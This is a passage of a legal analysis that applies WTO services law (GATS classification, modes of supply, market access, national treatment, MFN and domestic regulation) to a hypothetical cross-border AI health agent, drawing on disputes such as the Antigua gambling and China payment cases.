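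The two positions are compatible because Dr. AI's maker processes photographs to sell a diagnosis and doesn't sell data processing. The panel in *EC–Bananas III* drew a similar line. A wholesaler that stores and sorts goods to resell them supplies wholesale services, but storage sold separately belongs in its own category.

### Old commitments and new technology

Country B might accept that the agent's service is medical but object that nobody who wrote "medical services" in 1994 had software in mind. China made a similar argument about music. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it made a commitment on "sound recording distribution services", but it later barred foreign-invested companies from online distribution. When the United States complained, China replied that the commitment covered only physical products such as CDs, because online music had become an established business, with laws to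 govern it, only after the negotiations.

The panel found that electronic distribution was technically possible and already existed commercially before China joined. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the result without relying on that finding, holding that the words "sound recording" and "distribution" were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". Schedules impose continuing obligations with no end date. If each word kept its meaning from the day of signature, two members with identical entries could have different duties because they joined in different years. China also argued that any ambiguity should be resolved in its favour because it bore the obligation, but the Appellate Body found no ambiguity left to resolve.

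Peng, in *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, doubts that this approach has a natural limit. Taiwan opened "cellular mobile phone services" in 2002, when its negotiators had second-generation networks in mind, but on the Appellate Body's reasoning the commitment now covers 5G and whatever follows. Almost every entry in a GATS schedule is that generic, so old commitments would in effect extend to each new generation of technology. China had argued that members should open new markets through negotiation, since GATS provides for successive rounds of liberalisation.

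Much depends on whether AI advice is a new way of supplying an old service or a new service. Members discussed this question in the late 1990s and reached no agreement. A note from 1997 recorded three positions:

- Only services missing from the CPC are new.
- A service that was technically impossible at the time of the commitment is also new.
- Any service that negotiators did not foresee is new, even if the CPC's wording covers it.

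The Appellate Body's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the third position, but it does not entirely rule out the second, because the music panel had found that the technology already existed. Country B's best argument is that a video call only changes how a patient reaches a dermatologist, whereas the health agent removes the dermatologist. Country A would answer that the patient still receives an assessment of a mole and that "medical services" is at least as generic as "distribution". Country A has the better argument unless the entry or its CPC note mentions a profession.

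Some governments now write explicit reservations for new services instead of relying on interpretation. In several trade agreements, including those with Chile, Mexico and Switzerland, Japan has reserved the right to restrict services that it did not recognise, and had no reason to recognise, when the agreement entered into force. The reservation also covers any mode of supply that was not technically feasible for a service at that time. GATS schedules of the 1990s generally have no such clause.

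### An agent that advises, books and pays

Dr. AI only diagnoses, while the health agent also finds a clinic, reserves a slot and pays the deposit. A panel would have to decide whether the agent supplies one service or several. The closest precedent is *China–Electronic Payment Services* (2012), a dispute over services that let people pay by card.

The United States described card payment services as a system in which a company such as Visa approves a purchase, passes information between the banks, calculates what each bank owes and helps to transfer the money. China had made a commitment on "all payment and money transmission services", but argued that approval, clearing and settlement were separate services, and that clearing and settlement belonged to a category missing from its schedule. The WTO panel accepted that each element could be a separate service, but found that none was enough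 on its own to process a card payment. It concluded that together they formed an "integrated service", which the payment commitment covered. This was so even though in some countries, such as France, different companies supply different parts.

China had also wanted the panel to start with the category that China considered most specific. The panel declined, because the United States had relied on a different category and it was not obvious which of the two was more specific. It took its description of the services from the American request for a panel and started with the schedule line that the United States relied on. A complaining government therefore has some influence over classification. In the health case, Country A would describe the agent as software that processes photographs and bookings, and the panel would start with Country B's line on data processing. When China complained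 in 2020 about American restrictions on TikTok and WeChat, it said the two apps fell under American commitments in five sectors, from advertising to telecommunications.

The panel's approach would not obviously turn the health agent into one service. A card payment fails if any element is missing, but the advice about the mole is useful even if the user books the appointment by telephone. The three functions would probably separate as follows:

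| What the agent does | Likely classification | Country B's promise in mode 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the photograph and advises | Medical services | None made |
| Finds a clinic and books a slot | Unclear: perhaps data processing, perhaps a residual "other" category | Full, if it is data processing |
| Pays the deposit from the user's card | No payment service, if the company only passes on the card details | Not relevant |

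Booking is difficult to classify because W/120 was written before online intermediaries existed. Zhang raises the same problem for hotel booking sites, which do not fit the definition of hotel services and might fall under "other" tourism services. Peng contrasts two cases in which the EU's Court of Justice classified Uber as a transport service, because it had decisive influence over the terms of the ride, and Airbnb as an online intermediary, because hosts could let their rooms without it. The health agent resembles Airbnb, since the clinic sets its own prices and also takes bookings by other means. If the company set appointment prices or employed the dermatologists, its booking function would look much more like part of a medical service.

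The company might gain little from the split. Country B could lawfully block the advice, and few users would want a booking function for a condition that the agent can't discuss. Presenting the whole agent as an integrated service is also risky. The payment panel described an integrated service as "new and distinct" from its components, and Zhang notes that a government could use this to argue that it has promised nothing unless its schedule names the combination. Zhang mentions Google, Facebook and many mobile apps as services that this argument could affect. China had the opposite concern about the ruling. It told WTO members that if every "necessary" or "essential" component took the classification of the whole, the separate sectors on which they had negotiated would become "an undifferentiated mass".

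A general-purpose agent might check a mole, file a tax return and book a train for the same user. If its services are classified by output, each task falls in a different sector. A country that banned all AI agents would then have to defend the ban under many lines of its schedule, and a full commitment on any one of them might be enough to put the country in breach. A ban on health advice by AI is easier to defend because it affects only one or two lines.

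### From where: the mode of supply

When the user uploads her photograph, she is in Country B and the company is in Country A, so the service crosses the border in mode 1. The panel in *Gambling* held that a mode 1 commitment covers all means of delivery, including post, telephone and the internet.

Country B might reply that much of the service happens on its own territory, where the clinic and perhaps the company that handles the card payment are located. Mexico made a similar argument about telephone calls. American operators carried calls to the border and handed them to Mexican operators, mainly the former monopoly Telmex, which completed them. When the United States complained about the fees for this, Mexico denied that there was any cross-border supply, since the American operators did not themselves carry the calls inside Mexico.

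The panel rejected the argument. CUTS's *The Mexico Telecoms Case* (2023) quotes the panel's reasoning that telecommunications services normally require a link with another operator, so a supplier need not operate or be present at both ends. The panel added that a supplier who subcontracts parts of a service still supplies that service. According to USTR's summary, *Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services*, the panel found in its ruling, circulated on 2 April 2004, that Mexico had failed to ensure connection at cost-oriented rates. On the same reasoning, the health agent stays in mode 1 even though a clinic's booking system and a local payment company complete what the user asked for.

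The ruling has weaknesses as a precedent. Neven and Mavroidis, in *Mexico Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services*, argue that the American operators supplied no cross-border service, because a service can hardly cross a border when the caller and the phone company are both in the United States. Their criticism does not affect the health case, where the paying user is in Country B and the company is outside it. *Telecommunications and the World Trade Organization* notes that neither government fully agreed with the panel, but neither appealed, so the Appellate Body never reviewed the point.

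#### The line between mode 1 and mode 2

The line between mode 1 and mode 2 (consumption abroad) matters because governments usually left mode 2 open and were more cautious about mode 1. Country B's entry for medical services follows that pattern, with "none" (no limitations) for mode 2 and "unbound" (no commitment) for mode 1. Country A would therefore want to argue that the user went to Country A electronically, much as a patient flies abroad to see a specialist.

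The 2001 guidelines give this reading some support, because they treat ship repair abroad as mode 2 even if only the ship travels and its owner stays at home. The user in Country B also stays at home and sends something abroad for examination, though it is a photograph.

Scholars have tried to separate mode 1 from mode 2 by asking who starts the exchange. Damtie (2026), in *"Mode Switching" as an Interpretational Problem under Articles XVI and XVII*, reports their distinction between information that a supplier "pushes" to the consumer and information that the consumer "pulls" from the supplier, and assigns pulled services to mode 1 and pushed ones to mode 2. The opposite would fit the treaty better, since a consumer who fetches a service from a foreign server looks more like a traveller than one who receives it at home. Either version of the test works badly for agents. The user starts the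 conversation, but the agent may remind her three weeks later to photograph a mole again, and she would hardly expect the reminder to change the legal regime.

A panel would probably choose mode 1, because the user reads the advice in Country B, as in the WTO Secretariat's tele-medical example, and attends an appointment there. If every visit to a foreign server were consumption abroad, very little online trade would remain in mode 1. But if the user consults the agent while on holiday in Country C, the service goes from Country A into Country C, and Country C's schedule applies to any restriction that Country C imposes.

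#### Servers in Country B

A company that wants faster responses, or that has to keep health records in Country B, may run its model on machines there. GATS defines commercial presence as any type of business or professional establishment, including a subsidiary, branch or representative office, for the purpose of supplying a service. Three arrangements would probably have different results:

- **The company rents capacity from a data centre in Country B.** It has no establishment of its own, and the data centre is a subcontractor, as the Mexican operators were. Mode 1 still seems right, because the company contracts with the user, monitors the model and updates it from Country A.
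- **The company sets up a subsidiary that owns servers, employs staff and contracts with users.** This is mode 3.
- **The user downloads a small version of the model, which runs on her phone.** The medical analysis happens entirely in Country B, and what crosses the border is software. Country A would have a stronger case for treating the sale as a computer service, or even a good.

In the first case, Country B might argue that a service has not come from abroad if a machine in Country B produces it for a user there. But GATS defines "supply" as including production, distribution, marketing, sale and delivery, and most of these still take place in Country A. A rule based only on the processor's location would also be easy to manipulate, because cloud companies move work between data centres all the time.

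Some services need several modes at once. The company might read photographs from Country A, keep a support office in Country B and send a dermatologist there for three months. Under the guidelines, each mode has its own commitment, even if the service requires several. Full access in mode 3 is therefore of little use if Country B blocks the data that the office needs from abroad. Damtie argues that panels should read the commitments together and consider how a restriction on one mode affects the others. This reading would make commitments more useful to suppliers, but it would also bind governments in modes that they deliberately left out, and a panel would need stronger support in the text to adopt it.

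Panels have assessed each mode separately. In the payment dispute, China's measures breached its market access commitment in mode 3 and its national treatment commitments in modes 1 and 3. The American claim on market access in mode 1 failed because China had left that entry mostly unbound. *The WTO Outlaws the Privileges of the Chinese Payment Services Giant*, an analysis published by the American Society of International Law, notes that respondents in earlier disputes had lost their arguments about the scope of their schedules, while China partly succeeded.

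#### Acting in a third country

Agents also act in third countries. Suppose a user in Country B is about to move to Country C and asks an agent operated by a company in Country A to book a dermatologist there. The company still supplies its advice and booking service from Country A to a consumer in Country B, which is mode 1. The clinic supplies a different service, the appointment, when the user arrives in Country C.

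If Country C forbids its clinics to accept bookings from AI agents, Country A can complain only about trade that Country C has promised to open. Whether that promise covers the booking service could depend on who pays the company. If the clinic pays a commission for each patient, Country A's position is stronger, because the company is then supplying a service from Country A to a consumer in Country C. If only the user pays, Country C can argue that the consumer is in Country B and that it has promised nothing about services between two other countries.

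### Who supplies the service

GATS defines a service supplier as any person that supplies a service, and a person as either a human being or a legal entity. An AI agent is neither, however much of the work it does, so the supplier is the company that offers it. Mode 4 does not apply when an agent logs into a clinic's website in Country B, because the agent is not a natural person present there. An agent cannot be a consumer either. If a clinic in Country B uses its own agent to negotiate the appointment, the trade is still between the company, the clinic and the user.

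Under the treaty, national law determines what counts as a legal entity. If a country gave AI systems legal personality, it could claim that its agents were suppliers with treaty rights, a possibility the drafters had no reason to exclude. A company that an AI manages without employees needs no such reform because it is already a legal entity.

Several companies usually stand behind one agent. Suppose that the company in Country A built the health agent on a general-purpose model from a developer in Country D and runs it with a cloud provider from Country E:

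| Company | What it supplies | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer, Country D | Access to a general-purpose model | The company in Country A |
| Cloud provider, Country E | Computing capacity | The company in Country A |
| Agent company, Country A | Skin advice and booking | The user in Country B |

The user is the consumer, even though she gives the instructions. Under the reasoning of *Mexico–Telecoms*, the company in Country A remains the supplier of the advice although others contribute the model and the computing. The payment panel went further and accepted that several companies "acting in concert" can supply one service, including the outside processors that work for banks. The developer in Country D could therefore argue that it jointly supplies the health advice, but the argument would be weak if it sold the same model to thousands of unrelated businesses.

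The arrangement changes if a clinic in Country B buys the agent and offers it to patients under its own name. The clinic would then be a deployer in the EU AI Act's terms and the supplier of the medical advice under GATS. Since the clinic is domestic, its dealings with its own patients are not international trade. The company's sale of an AI tool to the clinic does cross the border, and it looks much more like a computer service. Under the invented schedule, the company would move from a line where Country B has promised nothing to one where it has promised full access. Country B could still regulate how its clinics practise medicine, but a rule against using foreign tools would affect a service it had agreed to open.

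### Origin, ownership and control

GATS protects suppliers of other WTO members, so a panel also needs to know which member a company belongs to. The test depends on the mode of supply. For cross-border supply, a company belongs to the member under whose law it was set up, provided that it has "substantive business operations" in that member or any other member. The owners' nationality does not matter, so the company in Country A is still a company of Country A even if investors from a dozen countries own it.

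For commercial presence, the local establishment is often a company under Country B's own law, so whether it counts as a foreign supplier under GATS depends on who owns or controls it. Ownership means holding more than 50% of the equity, and control means having the power to name a majority of the directors or otherwise legally direct the company's actions. A subsidiary in Country B that belongs to the company in Country A therefore counts as a supplier of Country A, regardless of who owns the parent.

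The requirement of substantive operations excludes companies that exist only on paper, but GATS does not define "substantive". A company that runs an agent may have three employees, rented servers and a million users. Its small staff should not disqualify it if those employees run the business from Country A. If the company has only a postal address there and its founders live and work in a country outside the WTO, Country B would have good grounds to treat it as a shell.

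A similar test decides who benefits from regional trade agreements. Under Article V:6 of the WTO's services treaty (GATS), a company set up under the law of one party to such an agreement is entitled to its benefits if it has substantive business operations in the parties' territory, even if it belongs to a supplier from a WTO member outside the agreement. A developer from Country D could set up a company with a working office in Country A and use Country A's trade agreement with Country B, which may contain better commitments than GATS.

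A few countries, including Iran and Algeria, are not WTO members. If a developer in one of them sells directly to users in Country B, no government can invoke GATS on its behalf, and Country B may ban its agent without breaking any commitment under the treaty.

The harder case is a company in Country A that builds its agent on a model from a country outside the WTO. The company is still a supplier of Country A and its service comes from there, so if Country B banned agents that use the model, the ban would affect trade between two WTO members and Country A could complain. Country B would have to justify the ban as it would any other restriction on the company, for example by showing that the model is unsafe. The model's origin outside the WTO would not be enough by itself.

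Article XXVII also allows Country B to deny the benefits of GATS to a service if it establishes that the service comes from the territory of a non-member, or to a company if it establishes that the company does not belong to any other member. Suppose the company in Country A sends every photograph to the developer's servers in the non-member country, where the model reads it and writes the advice. Country B could then argue that the service comes from there and that the company in Country A only resells it. The company would point to its own testing, its contract with the user and its responsibility for the result. Country B has the burden of proof and would probably fail if the company did the safety work itself, but it would have a much better chance if the company had added only a name and a payment page.

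## Bans, local-presence duties and unequal treatment

Suppose a panel classifies the health agent's booking function as data processing, which Country B has fully opened in mode 1, and its advice as a medical service, which Country B has not. Country A can then challenge a rule on bookings as a denial of market access or of national treatment. It can challenge a rule on the advice only under the general duties, chiefly most-favoured-nation treatment (MFN).

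### What market access covers

A market access promise rules out only the six kinds of limit in Article XVI:2 of GATS, but rules on AI agents could fall under any of them:

| Limit on | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| (a) The number of suppliers | Country B licenses one national health agent and no others |
| (b) The total value of transactions or assets | Agents may handle at most 5% of what patients pay to clinics |
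| (c) The total number of operations or quantity of output | Agents may make at most 10,000 bookings a month |
| (d) The number of people employed | A supplier may employ at most 20 people to check its agent's work |
| (e) The legal form of the supplier | A supplier must form a joint venture with a local hospital |
| (f) Foreign capital | Foreigners may own at most 49% of a supplier |

The first four also cover economic needs tests, in which an authority admits a new supplier only if it finds that the market needs one. A limit is covered whether or not it also applies to domestic companies. *Rien ne Va Plus?*, Pauwelyn's 2005 article on the reach of market access, gives the example of a cap of ten new banks of any nationality. A footnote to (c) excludes limits on inputs, so a cap on the computing power a company may use for its agent would probably not breach that paragraph.

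Governments are more likely to ban particular uses of AI than to set quotas, which are rare. The main precedent on bans is a dispute about online betting.

### The online betting case

Jay Cohen, an American, ran an internet sports-betting business from Antigua. A US court sent him to prison under the Wire Act, a 1961 federal law that forbids businesses to take bets by wire. Antigua and Barbuda had developed online gambling to make its economy less dependent on tourism, and in March 2003 it began a WTO dispute against the United States.

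The US schedule listed "other recreational services (except sporting)", with "none" (no limitations) under mode 1. The United States said that it had never meant to open gambling and that "sporting" included it. The Appellate Body disagreed, relying on the 1991 sector list and the classification behind it, which put gambling among the other recreational services.

Antigua first challenged the "total prohibition" that all the American laws together amounted to, but the panel required it to identify particular laws. Eight state laws then dropped out on appeal because Antigua had not argued its case on them properly, which left the Wire Act and two other federal laws. Country A would likewise have to show which specific provision of Country B's law makes it impossible for foreign agents to operate.

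None of the three federal laws contained a number, so the United States argued that they could not be limits "in the form of numerical quotas", as paragraph (a) requires. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument in *United States* (2005), reasoning that a limit's quantitative nature matters more under the paragraph than its form, and that zero is a quantity. The panel had thought it absurd that, on the American reading, a law saying "all foreign services are prohibited" would escape Article XVI. The Appellate Body also relied on guidelines that negotiators had used in 1993, which describe a nationality requirement as equivalent to a zero quota. It concluded that a ban on remote supply in a sector with a full commitment is a zero quota under both (a) and (c).

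The Appellate Body accepted that the United States' laws were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that it applied them equally to foreign and domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races.

The United States had until 3 April 2006 to comply, and in 2007 a compliance panel found that it had failed to. Antigua then asked for permission to suspend US$3.443 billion a year of its own obligations towards the United States, based on its estimate of the exports it would have made if the United States had opened its whole market for remote gambling. The United States replied that it would never have opened more than betting on horses. The arbitrators said in their decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007), that the assumed form of compliance had to be plausible but did not have to be the most likely one. A majority of the three based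 the calculation on horse racing alone, and the arbitrators awarded Antigua US$21 million a year, less than 1% of its request.

Antigua bought about US$102 million of services a year from the United States, so it could in theory have retaliated by restricting those. The arbitrators accepted that this would hurt Antigua and barely affect the United States, and let Antigua suspend intellectual property rights such as copyrights and patents instead. WTO members gave final authorisation in January 2013, when Antigua complained that the United States had "simply failed to respond or do anything" (Intellectual Property Watch, 2013). Four years later Antigua was still only threatening to use the right. By Antigua's count, the United States owed it some US$200 million and had offered about US$2 million (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017).

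The United States announced in May 2007 that it would withdraw gambling from its schedule, as GATS allows in return for compensation. *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl 2009), written for a US government journal, treats the case as an example of how commitments can have unexpected and undesirable consequences. Governments that wrote "none" next to data processing in 1994 could face the same situation with AI agents.

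### When a quality rule becomes a quota

The zero-quota ruling matters because it treats a ban as a market access limit. In an opened sector, such a limit is a breach even if it applies equally to foreign and domestic suppliers, so the government has to justify it under one of the exceptions. A rule about quality, such as a safety standard, is lawful in principle if it treats both alike.

Pauwelyn argues that the Appellate Body put the American betting laws in the wrong category. On this view, Article XVI concerns maximum limits that no supplier can overcome. When a country admits only ten banks, the eleventh stays out however good it is. Quality rules set minimum requirements that a supplier can in principle meet. A driving test, for example, keeps bad drivers off the road but is not a quota on taxis. According to Pauwelyn, the American laws set a standard for how companies must supply gambling,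 namely face to face, and they applied to Americans too. If every rule that keeps somebody out were a zero quota, most regulation in opened sectors would already be illegal, and WTO members would have little reason to keep negotiating separate rules on licences and standards.

Trade in goods follows different rules, which supports this criticism. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, point out that a similar measure on goods would have come under the national treatment rule of the goods treaty. A country that bans both domestic and imported asbestos does not have to defend the ban as an import quota.

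The weak point in Pauwelyn's argument is the claim that Antiguan companies could meet the standard of face-to-face betting. They could do so only by opening a betting shop in the United States, which is commercial presence, or by sending staff there. The US commitment covered mode 1, supply from abroad, and no company can supply face-to-face betting from an office in Antigua. The Wire Act closed the promised way of supplying the service to everybody, unlike a driving test, which leaves it open to anyone who passes.

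One possible test is whether a supplier can comply with a rule and still supply the service in the mode that the country opened. This test fits the Appellate Body's result, but the Appellate Body did not adopt it and declined to draw a general line between quantitative and qualitative measures. It also said that "in the form of" does not mean "that have the effect of", so a rule that merely makes a service expensive should not count as a quota.

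### Human approval and the EU's prohibitions

Country B requires a human to approve what a health agent does. This restricts bookings, for which Country B has promised full market access. Country A would call the rule a zero quota on bookings by unsupervised agents. The gambling panel's finding that a commitment covers every service within the sector supports this argument, and the United States did not contest that finding on appeal. A ban on part of a sector can therefore be enough to breach the commitment.

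But a panel would have to decide how small a part of a sector can count as a separate service. If booking without a nurse is a separate service, then so is surgery without an anaesthetist, and every safety rule in an opened sector sets a zero quota on whatever it forbids. A panel would probably not go that far. The company can comply from Country A by hiring nurses there and connecting them to the system. This raises its costs, perhaps a lot, but it can still book appointments across the border. The approval rule is therefore more like the driving test than the Wire Act.

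The outcome would change if Country B required the nurse to live there. No company could then supply the service entirely from abroad, just as the betting companies could not. A rule that no AI system may book medical appointments would be even easier to challenge. Governments that want a human in the loop face less legal risk if they let that person work from another country.

The problem is greater for the practices prohibited by the EU AI Act, because the EU made wide commitments on computer services. Its 1994 schedule lists "none" (no limitations) for data processing and software in modes 1, 2 and 3, for both market access and national treatment. For medical services, the mode 1 entry is "unbound" (no commitment), so a ban on AI diagnosis from abroad would give no grounds for a market access claim.

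A company in Country A might sell employers a program that judges call-centre workers' moods from their voices. The Act forbids this except for medical or safety reasons. If the service counts as data processing, the EU has closed part of a sector it promised to keep fully open, and no redesign would let the company keep selling mood scores for ordinary management purposes. Under the gambling ruling, that looks like a zero quota. The EU could answer that it has banned one purpose of a product and that the company may still sell the same program to clinics. That argument is reasonable, but the American laws in the gambling case also banned one use of the telephone wires, and the ruling still treated them as a zero quota.

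Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, finds "potential for conflict" between these prohibitions and both GATS and the WTO's agreement on technical rules for goods. The word "potential" seems right, because a prohibition that breached the market access promise might still be lawful. The EU would defend most of its prohibitions on grounds such as public morals or privacy.

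The ban on "nudification" systems eliminates the market for apps whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs without their consent, because no version of such an app is lawful. A general image generator can stay on the market if its maker builds in reasonable safeguards, so for that company the rule is a minimum requirement.

The Act also prohibits the use of banned systems, so it binds the employer as well as the seller. It is unclear whether Article XVI covers rules aimed at customers. The gambling panel thought that laws against placing bets did not limit suppliers. Antigua appealed, and the Appellate Body found that it did not need to decide the question. Country B could try to take advantage of this uncertainty by forbidding its clinics to buy foreign agents, though it would be odd if a government could meet its commitments to suppliers while penalizing all their customers.

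### Is an AI adviser like a human one?

To succeed in a national treatment claim, Country A must show that its company, or the service the company supplies, is "like" a domestic one, and that Country B's rule makes the conditions of competition worse for the foreign side. A separate rule for foreigners can pass this test if it leaves them no worse off.

The main authority on likeness is *Argentina–Financial Services* (2016). Argentina treated countries that did not exchange tax information with it as "non-cooperative" and put special burdens on dealings with them. For example, its tax authority presumed that money arriving from such a country was undeclared income. Carlson's *Argentina* (2016) counts eight such measures, covering tax, finance, foreign exchange and registration. Panama complained, and the panel presumed that suppliers from cooperative and non-cooperative countries were "like"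 because the difference in treatment was linked to origin.

The Appellate Body reversed this. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, it asked whether the services and suppliers were "in a competitive relationship". A panel may presume likeness only if a measure distinguishes exclusively by origin, because then there can be suppliers that are the same in every other respect. Argentina's measures instead depended on the exchange of tax information. The US trade office, the USTR, had argued in the case that the Argentine decree set out criteria and did not discriminate exclusively by national origin on its face. Without the finding on likeness, Panama's discrimination claims failed. The Appellate Body also held that the second step concerns only competition, so a government's regulatory reasons are considered later, under the exceptions.

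Rules on AI agents usually distinguish by technology rather than origin, so a complaining country would not get the presumption that the services are "like". It would have to prove that services supplied by AI agents compete with those supplied by people.

Chander imagines a country that bans automated decisions on insurance coverage. The country has opened its insurance market to foreign companies with a local establishment (mode 3). Its own insurers use little technology, while the foreign ones rely on AI. Chander thinks the ban could be challenged both as a zero quota and for favouring domestic insurers.

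The second claim depends almost entirely on likeness. Suppose that 18 of the 20 foreign insurers decide by software, but only 5 of the 100 domestic ones do. If the two kinds of insurance count as like services, the ban plainly leaves the foreign side worse off, because it forces 90% of foreign insurers but only 5% of domestic ones to rebuild their operations. If they do not, the foreign insurers can compare themselves only with the five domestic insurers that use software, which face the same ban, and the claim fails.

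There is a strong case that insurance services are "like" whether people or AI agents provide them. Customers buy cover against fire or illness, compare prices, and may never learn whether a person or an AI agent decides on claims. The regulating country could reply that some customers choose an insurer because a person will listen to them, but it would need evidence that this affects sales.

Medical advice is a harder case, because the patient is paying for judgement. The health agent answers at any hour at almost no cost, but a dermatologist can examine the rest of the skin, cut out a sample and lose a licence over a serious mistake. In *EC–Asbestos*, a dispute over goods, the Appellate Body accepted that health risks can count in deciding whether products are alike, since they affect a product's physical properties and consumers' demand for it. If the agent missed more melanomas than doctors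 do and patients knew it, that would weigh against likeness.

Patients' behaviour is the best evidence of whether the agent competes with a human service. If patients stop going to a nurse or family doctor for a first look at a mole once the agent is available, the agent competes with those providers. It doesn't compete in the same way with the dermatologist, to whom it sends patients. A panel could reasonably find that the agent's service is "like" the first look but not the dermatologist's service, even though humans provide both and both concern the same mole.

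In the health case, Country A can bring a national treatment claim only about bookings. Likeness is much easier to prove for bookings, since patients hardly care whether a receptionist, a website or an agent reserves their appointment. Country A would also need to show that the approval rule falls mainly on foreign suppliers, for instance because domestic booking sites leave the choice to the patient and therefore don't count as agents.

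Some newer agreements offer another route. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the UK, forbids its members to treat digital products from another member less favourably than other like digital products. The term covers computer programs, text and images that are produced for sale and can be sent electronically, so it avoids the dispute over goods and services. A skin-check model downloaded to a phone fits the definition well. Advice that an agent writes for one patient fits less well because it is closer to a service.

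### Rules aimed at one country's AI

Country B may ban all foreign health advice by AI, but MFN prevents it from singling out advice from Country A. A rule that names a country is the easiest to challenge, because it distinguishes by origin and the presumption of likeness applies. The 2024 US law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the market comes close to such a rule. It covers certain apps controlled by companies or people in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. China and Russia are WTO members and could bring a dispute, in which the United States would almost certainly rely on the security exception.

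Governments can also ban named companies' services. In June 2020 India blocked 59 apps linked to China, including TikTok and WeChat, saying they threatened its sovereignty and security. The order listed apps, not countries, so India could have argued that it judged each app by its conduct. China suggested that the ban might break WTO rules but did not start a dispute. A panel would have had to ask whether apps from other countries with the same data practices had stayed on the market. If they had, the list would have looked like a disguised distinction by origin.

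Governments have more freedom to restrict foreign AI services on their own computers. Australia ordered its government departments to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from their devices in February 2025, and several other governments have similar rules. GATS Article XIII exempts government purchasing from the MFN, market access and national treatment rules, provided the government buys the service for its own purposes and not for resale. Whether a department "purchases" a free chatbot is debatable, but a panel would be unlikely to hold that a government must let its officials use a free foreign service when it could refuse to buy a paid one.

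Rules based on criteria other than origin are harder to challenge, as *Argentina–Financial Services* shows. Suppose Country B waives human approval for agents from countries whose regulators share incident reports with it. Country C's regulator does and Country A's does not. Country A cannot rely on the presumption that the services are alike, because the rule depends on information sharing. It would have to show that the agents compete, which should not be difficult if they check the same moles at similar prices. Country B would then need evidence that patients see an agent as a different kind of service when its regulator shares reports. Without such evidence, Country B's best argument would be under the exceptions.

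The same reasoning applies to a ban on models from one country. If Country B bars agents that run on models from Country D, the ban affects the company in Country A only because of the model it chose. Country A would point to a rival from Country C that does the same job with another model. Country D could also complain if its developers sell model access directly to businesses in Country B. The rule would be far easier to defend if Country B tested every model for the same flaw and barred those that failed.

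Neither the approval rule nor the EU's list of prohibited practices names a country, so a most-favoured-nation (MFN) claim against either would be weak unless officials enforced it selectively.

### Keeping a representative in the country

GATS has no general rule against Country B requiring a local representative. The requirement is not on the list in Article XVI:2 because it sets no numerical limit and does not prescribe a legal form. Pauwelyn cites WTO Secretariat notes that support this reading by listing residency, establishment and registration requirements among ordinary licensing requirements.

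The answer is different if "representative" means a branch or subsidiary. A duty to open an establishment abolishes cross-border supply, since the company can no longer serve users in Country B only from abroad. Members seem to have understood this, because many schedules reserve the right to impose such a duty with the words "commercial presence required" under mode 1. Country B's schedule has no such words next to data processing. A duty to set up a subsidiary would therefore risk being a zero quota on the booking service, and requiring a particular legal form could also breach paragraph (e).

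If hiring a local law firm is enough, national treatment is the more natural claim. The EU and Korean duties described earlier apply by their terms only to foreign suppliers, so the difference in treatment is obvious.

Country B could invoke a footnote to Article XVII, under which members need not compensate for disadvantages inherent in being foreign, such as distance. But the panel in *Canada–Autos* (2000) found that the footnote does not protect measures that themselves worsen the competitive position of suppliers already at a disadvantage. The cost of a representative comes from Country B's law rather than from distance, so the footnote probably gives Country B little help.

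Country B has a better argument on the facts. The duty puts foreign suppliers in roughly the position domestic ones are already in, with somebody on the territory who can receive an order. If a law firm charges US$3,000 a year to fill that role, a large company's prices won't change. But if forty countries imposed the same duty, a small company would owe US$120,000 a year before it had a single paying user in most of them. A panel would never consider that total, because it looks at one country's measure at a time. Korea's revenue and user thresholds address the problem by exempting small suppliers. Chander warns that size thresholds can themselves disadvantage foreign suppliers if local companies are all likely to stay below them.

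Newer trade agreements are stricter than GATS on local presence. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 had a clause on it, as do its successor, the USMCA, the CPTPP, and the agreement between Korea and the United States. The CPTPP says a member may not require a supplier to establish or maintain "a representative office or any form of enterprise", or to be resident, as a condition for supplying a service across the border. The EU's agreement with the UK has a similar clause that refers to an enterprise and residence. Under these clauses, Country A would only have to show that Country B requires local presence as a condition of supply, without proving discrimination or a quota.

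If Countries A and B had such a clause, it would clearly cover a duty to open an office or to have a director who lives in Country B. It is less clear whether it would cover a duty to appoint a representative. A law firm that keeps documents and answers letters under a written mandate is not the company's enterprise, and hiring it does not make the company resident in Country B. It is harder to say whether the firm is a "representative office". The words suggest an office that belongs to the supplier, and governments that want to keep their representative duties will read them that way. American AI companies could argue the opposite about Korea's duty, on the grounds that the representative is more than a mailing address because the law treats its breaches as the company's own.

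Unlike GATS commitments, these clauses apply to every service that a country has not listed as an exception. Governments often reserve health care. If Country B had reserved it, it could require a local presence for the medical advice, but not for the booking function unless the reservation covered that too.

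## Licences, testing and technical standards

Country B's second rule requires anyone who gives health advice to have a licence and every health agent to be tested before release. The rule sets no quota, applies equally to local and foreign companies, and lets the company stay in Country A. Most AI safety law takes this form, including the EU's duties on risk management, documentation and accuracy. The promises on market access and national treatment rarely cover such rules, so Country A would have to rely on Article VI of GATS, which deals with domestic regulation. If the AI were built into a physical product, a separate WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), would apply.

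### What Article VI requires

Paragraph 1 of Article VI requires a country to administer its general rules on services reasonably, objectively and impartially. It concerns how officials apply a rule, so Country B could breach it if its regulator approved local agents in three weeks and kept foreign ones waiting for a year, even if the test itself were faultless.

Paragraph 2 gives suppliers a right to a prompt review of administrative decisions. Roy notes in *Services Domestic Regulation* that paragraphs 1, 3 and 6 apply only in sectors where a country has made commitments. Paragraph 2 has no such limit, so the company could ask for a review of a refusal even though Country B has made no commitments on medical advice from abroad.

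Under paragraph 3, the regulator must decide on an application within a reasonable time after it is complete under Country B's own law. If Country B's only form asks for the applicant's medical degree, an application for a piece of software may never be complete.

Paragraph 4 contains the unfinished part. It instructs the Council for Trade in Services, the WTO body that oversees GATS, to write rules so that licences, qualification requirements and technical standards do not become unnecessary barriers. Under these rules, the requirements would have to:

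- rest on objective and transparent criteria, such as competence
- be no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service
- in the case of licensing procedures, not restrict supply in themselves

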